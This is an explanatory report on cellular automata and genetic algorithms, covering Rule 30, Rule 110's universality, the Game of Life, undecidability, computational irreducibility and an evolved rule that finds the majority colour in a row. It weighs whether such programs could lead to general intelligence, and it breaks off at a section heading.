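# Genetic algorithms and cellular automata: how they produce complex behaviour, and whether they lead to general intelligence

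## What are cellular automata and genetic algorithms?

Cellular automata and genetic algorithms are two kinds of computer program in which simple rules, repeated many times, produce results that the programmer did not work out beforehand. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At each step, all the cells change together under one rule that depends only on nearby cells. A genetic algorithm searches for solutions to a problem by keeping a population of candidates, encoded as strings of symbols, and repeatedly selecting the better ones, recombining them and mutating them. Living things inspired both ideas, which date from the early decades of the electronic computer. John von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could reproduce itself, and John Holland wanted to understand how populations adapt. Since evolution produced minds, researchers have long wondered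 whether such programs could lead to machine intelligence.

### Cellular automata

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012), four choices define a cellular automaton: the grid (a line of cells, a chessboard, or a lattice in more dimensions), the states a cell can take, the neighbourhood (which cells count as near), and the rule. The rule is a table that gives a cell's next state for every possible combination of states in its neighbourhood. Because each cell's next state depends only on its neighbourhood, a cell can affect a distant cell only through the cells in between. The states of all the cells at one moment are called the configuration.

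The simplest family with varied behaviour has a single line of cells, two colours (white, or 0, and black, or 1), and a neighbourhood made up of the cell and its immediate left and right neighbours. Three cells with two colours each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible arrangements. A rule assigns one of two new colours to each arrangement, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Many of them are equivalent when mirrored or when the colours are swapped, and MathWorld's *Elementary Cellular Automaton* puts the number of distinct rules at 88. The number of rules grows quickly with more colours or a larger neighbourhood. With k colours and a neighbourhood that reaches r cells to each side, there are k^(k^(2r+1)) rules, which is about 7.6 trillion for three colours and nearest neighbours.

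The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studied this family in the early 1980s, numbered the rules by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. Rule 30 has the outputs 00011110, which is 30 in binary:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A formula gives the same table: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. So if the centre and right cells are both white, the new cell takes the left cell's colour, and otherwise it takes the opposite colour.

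Anyone can run this rule on squared paper. Start with one black cell on an endless white line. For the cell just to its left, the calculation is 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1. For the black cell itself it is 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1, and for the cell to its right 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1. Every other cell has a white neighbourhood and stays white, so the second row is 111. The row after that needs five calculations, from left to right:

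```
0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1
0 XOR (1 OR 1) = 1
1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0
1 XOR (1 OR 0) = 0
1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1
```

Two more rounds of the same work give the rows that MathWorld's *Rule 30* lists:

```
step 0      1
step 1     111
step 2    11001
step 3   1101111
step 4  110010001
```

The pattern does not become regular after a few more rows. The number of black cells per row goes 1, 3, 3, 6, 4, 9, 5, 12, 7, and the column below the starting cell reads 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. Early versions of Wolfram's software Mathematica used Rule 30 to generate random numbers. On Wolfram Science, the website of his 2002 book, Wolfram calls the pattern "probably the single most surprising scientific discovery I have ever made".

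Wolfram then ran many rules from random starting rows and sorted the results into four classes.

| Class | What happens from a random start | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost every start ends in the same uniform configuration | Rules 250, 254 |
| 2 | The line settles into small separate structures that stand still or repeat | Rules 4, 108 |
| 3 | The pattern goes on looking largely random, with triangles and other small features | Rules 30, 90 |
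| 4 | Small structures form, move about and interact in complicated ways | Rules 54, 110 |

These classes are based on observation rather than proof. Wolfram recalls in *A New Kind of Science* that he drew them up by eye from thousands of pictures, and found only afterwards that measurable properties mostly matched them. Some assignments have also changed. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, put all 256 of the simplest rules in classes 1 to 3, but Rule 110 is now a standard example of class 4. The same paper gives a rough census of symmetric two-colour rules that depend only on how many nearby cells are black. Class 3 made up a quarter of these rules when the neighbourhood reached one cell each way and 73% when it reached three, while class 4 stayed at 6% or less. So random-looking behaviour is common, and moving, interacting structures are rare. Class 4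 interested Wolfram most because he suspected its members were universal, meaning that they could carry out any computation that any computer can, given a suitable starting configuration.

### The Game of Life

The best-known cellular automaton, the Game of Life, is two-dimensional. The Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised it, and Martin Gardner (1970) introduced it to the public in *The Game of Life, Part I*. It uses an endless grid of square cells, each labelled either live or dead, though the labels could just as well be black and white. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonals. A live cell stays live if it has two or three live neighbours, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three live neighbours. All cells update at once, and each update is called a tick.

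Conway chose these numbers after long experiment because he wanted patterns to behave unpredictably. He wanted no starting pattern to have a simple proof that it grows without limit. He also wanted some patterns that seem to grow without limit, and some small ones that change for a long time before they die out, freeze or fall into a cycle.

Three live cells in a row show the rule at work. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, each end cell has one and dies, and the dead cells directly above and below the middle each have three and come alive. The horizontal row becomes a vertical one, and a tick later it is horizontal again. The glider, which has five cells, is more interesting:

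```
tick 0   tick 1   tick 2   tick 3   tick 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

After four ticks the glider has the same shape again, one cell further down and to the right, and on an empty board it keeps travelling for ever. The rule includes nothing about movement or objects. Cells only switch on and off in place, and the glider is a shape that a person recognises from one moment to the next.

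Conway followed another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, for 460 ticks without learning how it would end. Programmers at Case Western Reserve University later found that it settles after 1,103 ticks, by which time it has sent off six gliders and left behind a scattering of still and blinking patterns. Conway also guessed that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and offered $50 to whoever proved or disproved it. LifeWiki's *Timeline of Life facts* records that Bill Gosper found a counterexample in the same year, a "gun" that fires one glider after another.

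### Genetic algorithms

A cellular automaton has no goal. A genetic algorithm does, and a person supplies it as a fitness function, the score that decides which candidates leave copies. The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Encode candidate solutions as strings, usually of 0s and 1s, and generate a random population of them. In an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, a robot has to find its way out of a room. Two bits stand for each move (forward, backward, left or right), so a plan of 100 moves is a string of 200 bits.
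2. Compute the fitness of every string. For the robot, this depends on how close to the exit the plan takes it.
3. Select pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter strings. A common method works like a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice in proportion to its fitness.
4. Cross over most pairs: cut both strings at the same random point and swap the tails. The remaining pairs pass on exact copies.
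5. Mutate the offspring by flipping each bit with a small probability, such as one in a thousand.
6. Replace the old population with the offspring and go back to step 2.

One round is a generation, and a typical run lasts from 50 to 500 generations or more.

TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a high school teaching page, works through an example by David Goldberg that is small enough to follow by hand. Each string has five bits and stands for a number x from 0 to 31, and its fitness is x². The best possible string is therefore 11111, which stands for 31. A string's expected number of copies is its fitness divided by the population's average fitness, which is 293 at the start.

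| String | x | Fitness | Expected copies | Copies the wheel gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 1.23 | 1 |

The weakest string drops out and the strongest gets two places. One copy of 11000 pairs with 01101, and a cut after the fourth bit gives 11001 (25) and 01100 (12). The other copy pairs with 10011, and a cut after the second bit gives 11011 (27) and 10000 (16). No bit happens to mutate. Average fitness rises from 293 to 439, and the best from 576 to 729. The new best string, 11011, is fitter than both of its parents because it combines the front of one with the back of the other, which is the purpose of crossover.

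The next generation shows the weakness of the method. By chance, the wheel does not select 01100, the only string left with a 1 in the middle position. The average score rises again, to 585, but the best score stays at 729. Every string now has a 0 in the middle, so crossover cannot produce anything better than 11011. Reaching 31 requires a mutation of the middle bit.

A genetic algorithm can also lose its best string from one generation to the next. In *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell (1996) scores four eight-bit strings by their number of 1s: 00000110 scores 2, 11101110 scores 6, 00100000 scores 1 and 00110100 scores 3. After one round of selection, crossover and mutation, the scores are 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average has risen from 3 to 3.5, but the string that scored 6 is gone. To prevent this, many practitioners copy the best string unchanged into the next generation.

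The procedure uses only the scores, not the fact that fitness is a square or that the left-hand bits count for more than the right-hand ones. The same program could work on robot plans, timetables or wing shapes, if someone can encode the candidates and score them. There is no agreed line between genetic algorithms and related methods. In the 1960s Ingo Rechenberg developed "evolution strategies" for adjusting the measurements of devices such as airfoils, and Lawrence Fogel and colleagues developed "evolutionary programming", which mutated simple abstract machines. In this report, "evolutionary search" means the whole family.

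### Von Neumann and Holland

Von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, began studying self-reproduction in the middle of the twentieth century. According to Gardner, his first design was a machine that roams a warehouse of parts and assembles a copy of itself. His friend Stanislaw Ulam suggested using an abstract grid instead. On a grid whose cells have 29 states and four neighbours each, von Neumann proved that a configuration of about 200,000 cells could reproduce itself. Copying alone would have been far easier, since around 1960 Edward Fredkin found a two-state rule that turns any starting pattern into four copies of itself. Von Neumann's configuration contained a general-purpose computer and a constructor that could build any configuration from a description, and it reproduced by using a description of itself. Conway developed the Game of Life while trying to simplify this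 work, according to LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life*.

Holland worked at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s. Rechenberg and Fogel were trying to solve engineering problems, but Mitchell writes that Holland wanted to study adaptation as it occurs in nature and find ways to bring its mechanisms into computers. His 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, presented the method as a simplified model of how species evolve. Rechenberg's first version had one parent and one mutated offspring. Holland used a population and added crossover, and he was the first to attempt a mathematical theory of why such a search should work.

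### The hope, and four words to keep apart

The hope that these programs could lead to intelligence rests on examples of simple rules producing complex results. In Rule 30 and the Game of Life, a few lines of rules produce intricate behaviour that their makers did not foresee. Biology offers a much bigger example, since random variation and natural selection produced human beings without anyone directing them. Mitchell wrote in 1995 that many AI researchers had given up on writing the rules of intelligence by hand and wanted to program simple rules from which intelligence would emerge. Neural networks and evolutionary computation were two ways to try this. If evolution could make minds out of chemistry, perhaps a computer could make them out of bit strings. Evolution shows that variation and selection were enough once, on a planet over billions of years, but it leaves open how much of that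 environment a computer would have to reproduce.

The argument shifts between complexity, unpredictability, open-endedness and intelligence, but a system can have some of these properties without the others. A complex pattern has a lot of varied structure, but it may still be easy to predict. Under Rule 90, for example, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black in the previous row. From one black cell, this rule draws an elaborate nest of triangles. The pattern from any other start is several of these nests laid over one another, with black cells cancelling in pairs, so distant rows can be computed without computing every row before them.

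A process is unpredictable if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by running it. When this is true in principle, and not just because we do not know a faster method, Wolfram calls the process computationally irreducible. Unpredictability is not a sign of achievement, since a series of coin tosses is also unpredictable.

An open-ended process keeps producing new and meaningful things without settling down. The R pentomino is not open-ended, because it stops producing new patterns after 1,103 ticks. Neither is Gosper's gun, which runs forever but only adds more gliders, nor Goldberg's search, which cannot improve once it reaches 11111.

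General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across most of the domains that humans can master. Rule 30 doesn't solve any problem, and the genetic algorithm solves only one, whose answer is 11111. A person has to write a new fitness function before the program can work on another.

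## Why is a simple automaton so hard to predict?

A cellular automaton is deterministic, so anyone who has the rule and the starting row can work out the colour of any later cell step by step. People who call it unpredictable can mean several things. Some mean that a small error in the starting row ruins the forecast, an effect that experiments can measure. Others mean that no general method can answer certain questions about the whole future, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear. Mathematicians have proved this for some questions. Others mean computational irreducibility, the idea that nobody can find the outcome much faster than by running the rule. Most of what Wolfram claims about irreducibility is still conjecture.

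### Small changes at the start

Rule 30 sets each new cell to left XOR (centre OR right), so changing the left cell always changes the new cell. The change moves one cell to the right at each step, so altering a starting cell always alters the cell t places to its right after t steps. In *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30*, Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz (2026) estimated how the other starting cells affect this target cell, using 5,000 random trials at each of several times up to step 20. Changing a starting cell fewer than t places to the target's left altered the target about half the time. Cells to its right mattered less the further away they were, because the right neighbour has no effect when the centre cell is black.

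A system can be sensitive in this way and still be easy to predict. Under Rule 90, changing one starting cell alters exactly the later cells that would be black in the pattern grown from a single black cell, so anyone can work out the changes in advance. Rule 22, which turns a cell black if exactly one of the three cells in its neighbourhood is black, was about as sensitive as Rule 30 in the same trials, and on both sides. Yet Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz proved an exact formula for the pattern that Rule 22 produces from one black cell. Small errors matter a great deal in weather forecasting because nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly. In a computer experiment, the experimenter chooses the starting row and knows it exactly, so the difficulty must come from something else.

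### How Rule 110 works as a computer

By 1985 Wolfram suspected that Rule 110 was universal, and in 1991 he asked a young assistant, Matthew Cook, to work out the details. According to Wolfram Science, Cook became convinced after a few months that nobody would ever prove it. Wolfram insisted that he continue, and in 1994 Cook succeeded with the help of a computer-aided design system he had built for the purpose. Cook published the proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004).

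Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives the rule in a form that is easy to remember. A white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay as they are. Rule 110 tends to fill the row with a repeating background of 14 cells, 00010011011111. Two copies of it side by side, with the row continuing in the same way in both directions, show what happens in one step:

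```
step 0   0001001101111100010011011111
step 1   0011011111000100110111110001
```

The second copy starts at the fifteenth cell in the upper row and the eleventh in the lower row, so the background moves four cells to the left. Small disturbances in this background keep their shape and travel at fixed speeds, like the glider in the Game of Life, and Cook calls them gliders too. When two gliders collide, they may pass through each other, vanish or turn into other gliders, depending on their types and exactly how they meet.

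These gliders are the parts from which Cook built a computer. He needed the simplest possible design that could still carry out any computation, and he invented one, the cyclic tag system. It has a tape, which is a string of Ys and Ns, and a fixed list of shorter strings. At each step it deletes the first symbol on the tape. If that symbol was a Y, it adds the current string from the list to the end of the tape, and if it was an N, it adds nothing. Then it moves on to the next string, going back to the top of the list after the last one. It halts if the tape is empty. Here are two such systems, both with a single Y on the tape at the start:

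| Step | Tape with the list YN, N | Tape with the list YN, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Y | Y |
| 1 | YN | YN |
| 2 | NN | NY |
| 3 | N | Y |
| 4 | Empty, so it halts | Y, as at the start |

Changing one letter in the list can turn a system that halts into one that repeats the same loop for ever. With longer lists, the behaviour can be as complicated as that of any computer program. Cook proved this by showing how to translate any Turing machine, an abstract computer whose head reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, into a cyclic tag system.

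What remained was to build a cyclic tag system out of gliders. It works as follows:

1. Groups of gliders that stay in place form the tape. According to Wolfram Science's *The Rule 110 Cellular Automaton*, the groups for the two symbols contain the same four structures and differ only in the spacing between them.
2. An endless stream of gliders comes in from the right, carrying the list over and over again. As *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains, each string in the stream begins with a "leader" glider, and the gliders behind it carry the data.
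3. The leader hits the nearest symbol on the tape and destroys it. If the symbol was a Y, the collision sends out gliders that turn the string behind the leader into a form that can cross the tape. If it was an N, the collision leads to the destruction of the string.
4. A second endless stream comes in from the left. Its gliders, called ossifiers, meet the strings that have crossed the tape and turn them into new, stationary symbols at the far end.

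The hard part is the timing, because a glider that arrives slightly early or late produces a different collision. For example, the length of every string in the list must be a multiple of six. An even length makes the next leader hit the next symbol correctly after the system rejects a string, and a length divisible by three lets leftover gliders pass through the ossifiers without harm. Cook meets this condition by adding five Ns after every symbol and five empty strings after every string in the list, so the real computation takes place on every sixth step.

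Richard (2008) gave a second proof, which treats the gliders as particles with formal rules for their collisions and avoids much of Cook's long case-by-case reasoning. Both proofs need an infinite starting row, with one pattern repeating to the left and another to the right. According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether the rule is universal when it starts from a finite pattern.

### Questions that no method can answer

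In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that takes the text of any program, uses the procedure to check whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite, running for ever if the answer is yes and halting if the answer is no. Given its own text, this new program would halt if and only if it did not halt, so the procedure cannot exist.

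The same result applies to Rule 110 because it is universal. Cook described how to turn any Turing machine into a starting row that eventually produces the sequence 01101001101000 if and only if the machine halts. A method that could tell, for every starting row, whether this sequence will appear could therefore also tell whether any given Turing machine halts. Since no such method is possible for Turing machines, none is possible for Rule 110. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

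The result is about all possible starting rows, so the answer for a particular row may still be obvious. The plain background, for instance, only moves sideways, so looking at one row is enough. Undecidability also depends on there being no limit on the number of steps. Running the rule will show whether the sequence appears near a given cell within the first million steps. If the sequence ever appears, a long enough run will show it, but if it has not appeared yet, no method can determine in every case whether it will.

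### Can anyone skip ahead?

Most practical questions about an automaton concern a fixed number of steps, such as what colour a certain cell will be after t steps. Running the rule answers this with about t² cell updates, because it must compute t rows and the earlier rows contain up to 2t + 1 relevant cells. The remaining question is whether a much faster method exists.

Rule 90 can be predicted without running it. In the pattern grown from a single black cell, the colour of the cell x places from the centre after t steps depends on two numbers, a = (t + x)/2 and b = (t − x)/2. If these are not whole numbers, the cell is white. If they are, the cell is black when their binary forms have no 1 in the same position, and white otherwise. After five steps, the cell three places from the centre has a = 4 (100) and b = 1 (001), so it is black. The cell one place from the centre has a = 3 (011) and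 b = 2 (010), which share a 1, so it is white. The same test shows that after 1,048,576 (2^20) steps, the whole row is white except for the two cells at its ends. Running the rule that far would take about a trillion cell updates.

Cook's proof left open whether Rule 110 might have a comparable short cut. He used the standard method of turning a Turing machine into a tag system, which in effect writes numbers as tally marks, so the imitation took exponentially more steps than the original machine. Each step did so little useful work that a clever method might have skipped most of them. Cook explains that the delay seemed hard to avoid because a tag system has almost no memory as it moves along its tape, so it cannot easily detect which symbols are next to each other. Without their order, it cannot use binary digits, whose value depends on their position.

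Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a way round this problem in *P-completeness of cellular automaton Rule 110* (2006). In their construction, the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the number that the original machine needs. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as some fixed power of the problem's size. Predicting t steps of Rule 110 is in P, since simulation solves it. Neary and Woods proved that it is also among the hardest problems in P, because every other problem in the class can be translated, with little computation, into a question about one cell of Rule 110. A general method for jumping ahead in Rule 110, as the formula does in Rule 90, would therefore drastically speed up the solution of every problem in P, at least on a computer with many processors working in parallel. Most theorists believe that this is impossible, but nobody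 has proved it. The theorem does not rule out smaller savings, such as a method that takes t^1.5 updates instead of t².

Wolfram's claim of computational irreducibility covers far more systems and rests on less proof. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram writes that he has suspected since the early 1980s that many systems allow no significant reduction in the work needed to determine their behaviour. The claim needs the word "significant" because some reduction is possible even for Rule 30. A table with 32 entries, one for each possible row of five cells, gives the result of two steps at once, which halves the number of rounds, and larger tables save more. An exact version of the claim has to specify a rule, a starting row, a question and the size of the saving it excludes.

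Universality does not prove the claim either. A universal rule carries out long computations from some starting rows, but it can also have starting rows whose future is trivial, as the background of Rule 110 shows. Of the 256 simplest rules, only Rule 110 and three rules equivalent to it have been proved universal. Wolfram Science expects that as many as 27 may be. Wolfram believes that Rule 30 is universal because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a conjecture that almost all systems with complex-looking behaviour are equally powerful as computers. But Rule 30 has no obvious gliders to build with, so nobody knows how to begin a proof like Cook's.

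### The centre column of Rule 30

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for the answers to three questions about the column of cells directly below the starting cell of Rule 30, when the start is a single black cell:

- Does the column go on for ever without settling into a repeating sequence?
- Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run?
- Does finding the nth cell always take an amount of work at least proportional to n?

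The third question is a precise but lenient test of irreducibility. Simulation takes about n² updates, so a method that took n^1.5 steps would be a real short cut, but it would not disprove Wolfram's conjecture.

The numerical evidence suggests that the answer to all three is yes. Wolfram reports no repetition in the first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are black and 499,974,962 white, a difference of 50,076. For a billion tosses of a fair coin, the standard deviation of the difference between heads and tails is about 31,600, so this is well within the range of chance. Every possible block of 22 cells appears within the first 59 million cells. Wolfram also ran many statistical tests and trained neural networks to predict the column, but found no regularity that would help.

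Such evidence can be misleading. Wolfram describes a four-colour rule whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps, then stays one colour for at least a million more. A column that repeats only after a trillion steps would pass every test run so far.

The most important proved result is Erica Jen's 1986 theorem that, from a finite start, at most one column of Rule 30 can ever become periodic. The argument depends on running the rule sideways. Since new = left XOR (centre OR right), left = new XOR (centre OR right). Two neighbouring columns therefore determine the column to their left, and repeating this step determines every column further left.

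If two neighbouring columns both repeated every p steps from step T onwards, every column to their left would do the same. But a column far enough to the left stays white until after step T + p, because the pattern has not reached it yet. Since it is white for a whole period, it would have to stay white for ever. This is a contradiction, because the left edge of the pattern is always black and eventually reaches that column. The argument also works for two columns that are some distance apart. There are only finitely many cells between them, so if both columns repeat, the cells between them must eventually repeat too, which brings back the case of neighbouring columns. The theorem still allows one column to repeat, and that could be the centre column.

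Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, ruled out the simplest way this could happen by proving that, from any finite start with at least one black cell, no column ever settles on a single colour. Jen's work had already ruled out a column that stays black, and Condrey ruled out one that stays white. If the centre cell stays white for ever, the sideways rule determines the left half of the row from the right half. Condrey showed that, unless the whole row is white, this left half has black cells at every other position, without end. That is impossible from a finite start, which only produces rows with finitely many black cells. If all the black cells lie within w cells of the centre, the exact limit on how long the centre can keep its starting colour is w + 2 rows, counting the first. Rule 90 has no such limit. A white centre with a black cell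 on each side stays white for ever, because the pattern is symmetrical and the two sides always cancel.

Condrey makes no claim about the next case, a column that alternates between black and white. No fixed limit of the same kind can exist there, because for any length of time, some finite starting pattern makes the column alternate for at least that long.

Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, studied the pattern along its diagonals, where it is more orderly. In the first rows of Rule 30, the last cell is always black, and from step 1 the cell before it alternates between black and white. Every diagonal parallel to the right edge also repeats, but Nersissian proved that the periods grow without limit: the mth diagonal has a period of at least about m/2, and usually a much longer one. According to the project page *Rule 30: One Black Cell*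 (2026), the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. The centre column crosses a deeper diagonal at every step, so the order along the diagonals does not carry over to it.

Nersissian also obtained a modest result about short cuts. For some columns in other automata, a simple rule based on the binary digits of n gives the colour of the nth cell, counting from the starting row. Rule 150, for example, turns a cell black if an odd number of the three cells above it are black. In the column next to its centre, the nth cell is black exactly when n in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. A machine with a few internal states can check this by reading the digits one at a time from the right. Nersissian proved that any such machine for the centre column of Rule 30 would need at least 8,191 states. This excludes a very simple digit rule but not a complicated one.

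Rule 30 differs from Rule 150 only where the centre and right cells are both black, and there it gives the opposite colour. Wolfram remarks that all the complexity of Rule 30 comes from this one exception. Rule 22 also differs from Rule 150 in a single case, where all three cells are black, yet a short formula gives the number of black cells in each row when it starts from a single black cell. Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz showed that the black cells in this pattern are at least four places apart at every even step, which keeps the pattern regular. Row m has 2ˢ black cells if m is even and 3 × 2ˢ if m is odd, where s is the number of 1s when m/2, rounded down, is written in binary. Row 3, for instance, has 3 × 2 = 6 black cells. Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz found no such formula for Rule 30.

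They did prove that if every cell of the starting row is equally likely to be black or white, so is every later cell of Rule 30. This is an average over all starting rows, so it does not show that the two colours are equally common in the centre column when the starting row has a single black cell. *Rule 30: One Black Cell* listed all three prize questions as open in October 2026, and none has a known solution as of early December.

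### Simpler descriptions on a larger scale

All these questions are about the exact colour of particular cells. Scientists who study gases or rivers rarely want that much detail, and a description that leaves most of it out may be easy to calculate even when the full behaviour is not. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this idea on cellular automata in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), using a method called coarse-graining. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and gave each block a single colour based on its contents. Then they looked for a simple rule for the blocks that would give exactly the right colours after every N steps of the original automaton, whatever the starting row.

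Some features of a random-looking automaton can be predicted easily. Rule 146, which belongs to Wolfram's random-looking class 3, is an example. It turns a cell black if all three cells above it are black, or if the only black one is at the left or right end. Divide the row into blocks of three cells, and call a block full if all its cells are black. Under Rule 146, three adjacent black cells can come only from five in the row above, which can come only from seven, and those only from nine. So a block is full after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were full before. Every finite run of full blocks therefore loses a block from each end every three steps until it disappears, and we can calculate when that will happen without knowing anything about the cells around it.

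Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained rules for 240 of the 256 simplest automata, including Rule 110. So even a universal automaton, about which some questions are undecidable, can have features that are easy to predict. But the figure of 240 overstates how manageable the automata are, because it doesn't measure how much each description leaves out. The block rule for Rule 146 tracks only the full blocks, which soon disappear from most random starts. Under Rule 110, the sequence 01010 cannot occur after the first row. If we divide each row into blocks of five and colour a block black only if it contains 01010, we can correctly predict that every later block will be white. This satisfies the definition of coarse-graining but gives almost no information.

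Rule 30 is one of the 16 automata for which they found nothing. Even the trick with an impossible sequence fails, because the sideways rule can be used to construct a previous row for any finite sequence of cells. Still, some large-scale features of its pattern follow a regular trend. From a single black cell, the left side of the pattern forms orderly stripes, and the boundary between these and the disorder moves steadily outwards. Wolfram measured its average speed over about the first 100,000 steps as 0.252 cells per step, and *Rule 30: One Black Cell* gives 0.244 over 524,288 steps. Nobody has proved that this speed will continue, but we can reasonably forecast that after ten million steps the stripes will end roughly two and a half million cells to the left of the centre. However, the only known way to find the colour of the centre cell at that step is to compute the pattern that leads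 to it.

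## Can a cellular automaton be made to do useful work?

Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but only from a starting row built for the purpose. Nobody would solve a practical problem this way. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, give the example of recognising faces by programming the Game of Life to imitate a computer that runs a face recogniser. Most researchers who want an automaton to do something useful instead treat the starting configuration as the input and look for a rule that turns it into the right answer. Such a rule is very hard to write by hand because its effects only appear after many steps, so they search for it with a genetic algorithm or gradient descent. Since 2024, some have also used the output of automata to train language models.

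### Evolving a rule that finds the majority

In the 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield, Peter Hraber and Rajarshi Das used a genetic algorithm to look for a rule that could find the majority colour in a row of black and white cells. If most cells are black at the start, the whole row should turn black, and otherwise it should turn white. An ordinary computer counts the cells, but in an automaton each cell reacts only to its neighbourhood, and there is nowhere to keep a total.

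The obvious rule gives each cell the majority colour among itself and the three cells on either side. It scores zero because the row freezes into stripes. Clusters merge into solid blocks, but the last cell of a black block has four black cells in its neighbourhood and three white ones, so it stays black. The white cell next to it stays white for the same reason.

Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das (1998), in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, describe the full experiment. The row had 149 cells joined in a ring, an odd number, so there could be no tie. A neighbourhood of seven cells has 2^7 = 128 possible arrangements, so a rule is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 rules. The population was 100 rules, and each generation had four steps:

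1. Generate 100 new starting rows, with the share of black cells spread evenly between none and all.
2. Run every rule on every row for up to 298 steps. A rule's fitness is the share of rows that end in the correct single colour, with no credit for being nearly right.
3. Copy the best 20 rules unchanged.
4. Fill the other 80 places by crossing random pairs of those 20 and flipping each bit with a probability of 0.016, which is about two flips per rule.

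The group ran this 300 times for 100 generations each. They then tested the best rules on 10,000 harder rows, in which a coin toss set the colour of each cell. About nine in ten such rows have between 65 and 84 black cells, so the majority is usually narrow.

In 11 runs, the best rule turned almost every row the same colour, which is the right answer for half of them. In 280 runs, the best rule expanded blocks. One of these rules turns the row black unless it contains at least eight adjacent white cells, in which case the white block spreads round the ring. Long white blocks are more common in rows that are mostly white, so this is a reasonable guess. Its fitness was about 0.9 during evolution but only about 0.6 on the harder rows. It also fails on longer rows, where a block of eight is likely to occur by chance, whichever colour has the majority.

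Only nine runs produced something better. This table gives the share of coin-toss rows that various rules classified correctly, including two rules from later searches by other groups:

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of seven cells | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block-expanding rule | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
| Best rule from the 300 runs | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Andre and colleagues | 0.828 | 0.765 | 0.723 |
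| Juillé and Pollack | 0.863 | 0.822 | 0.804 |

### How the best evolved rule works

Under the best rule from the 300 runs, the row soon settles into solid black and white regions. The border between two regions stays still if black is on the left and white is on the right. If white is on the left, a checkerboard appears between them and grows by one cell per step in each direction. Crutchfield and colleagues call these borders particles. Like the gliders in Rule 110, they travel at fixed speeds and collide in predictable ways.

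Their speeds explain how the rule compares regions much larger than a neighbourhood. Suppose that the ring has settled into one white region of 80 cells and one black region of 69:

1. The checkerboard starts at the moving border and eats into both regions, one cell per step on each side.
2. After 69 steps the black region is gone, and the right edge of the checkerboard hits the stationary border on the far side. Eleven white cells are left.
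3. The collision produces a new border, which moves left at three cells per step and leaves white cells behind it.
4. The left edge of the checkerboard is still moving left at one cell per step, so the new border gains two cells on it at every step. The checkerboard is 138 cells wide, so the new border catches up after another 69 steps, and the whole ring is white.

If the black region had been larger, the white one would have disappeared first and the ring would have turned black. With many regions, the same process happens between neighbouring regions and then between the larger regions that result.

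To test this explanation, the group built a model with no cells, only the particles, their speeds, their collisions and how often each type appeared. It correctly predicted the best rule's score of 0.775. For five of the rule's ancestors, one prediction was exact and the other four were too high, by about 8% at most. The particles also explain the rule's mistakes. Sometimes the wrong colour gains the majority while the regions are forming. At other times, black has the majority overall, but its regions are small and scattered among larger white ones, and they lose to them one by one.

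The group also traced how this rule evolved. An ancestor from generation 8 already produced checkerboards on some rows, but its fitness stayed at 0.61 when the researchers changed the rule-table entries that sustain the pattern. By generation 17, suppressing the checkerboard lowered fitness from 0.92 to 0.86. In that generation the border between black and white still drifted right by one cell every three steps, which gave black regions an unfair advantage. A descendant in generation 18 had a stationary border, and the score on coin-toss rows rose from 0.595 to 0.691. Biologists call a trait like the checkerboard, which appears without a use and later gains one, an exaptation.

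The automaton does the computing here without central control. But people chose the task, wrote the fitness function, and had to do a lot of analysis to understand the result.

### A hand-designed rule, and why none is perfect

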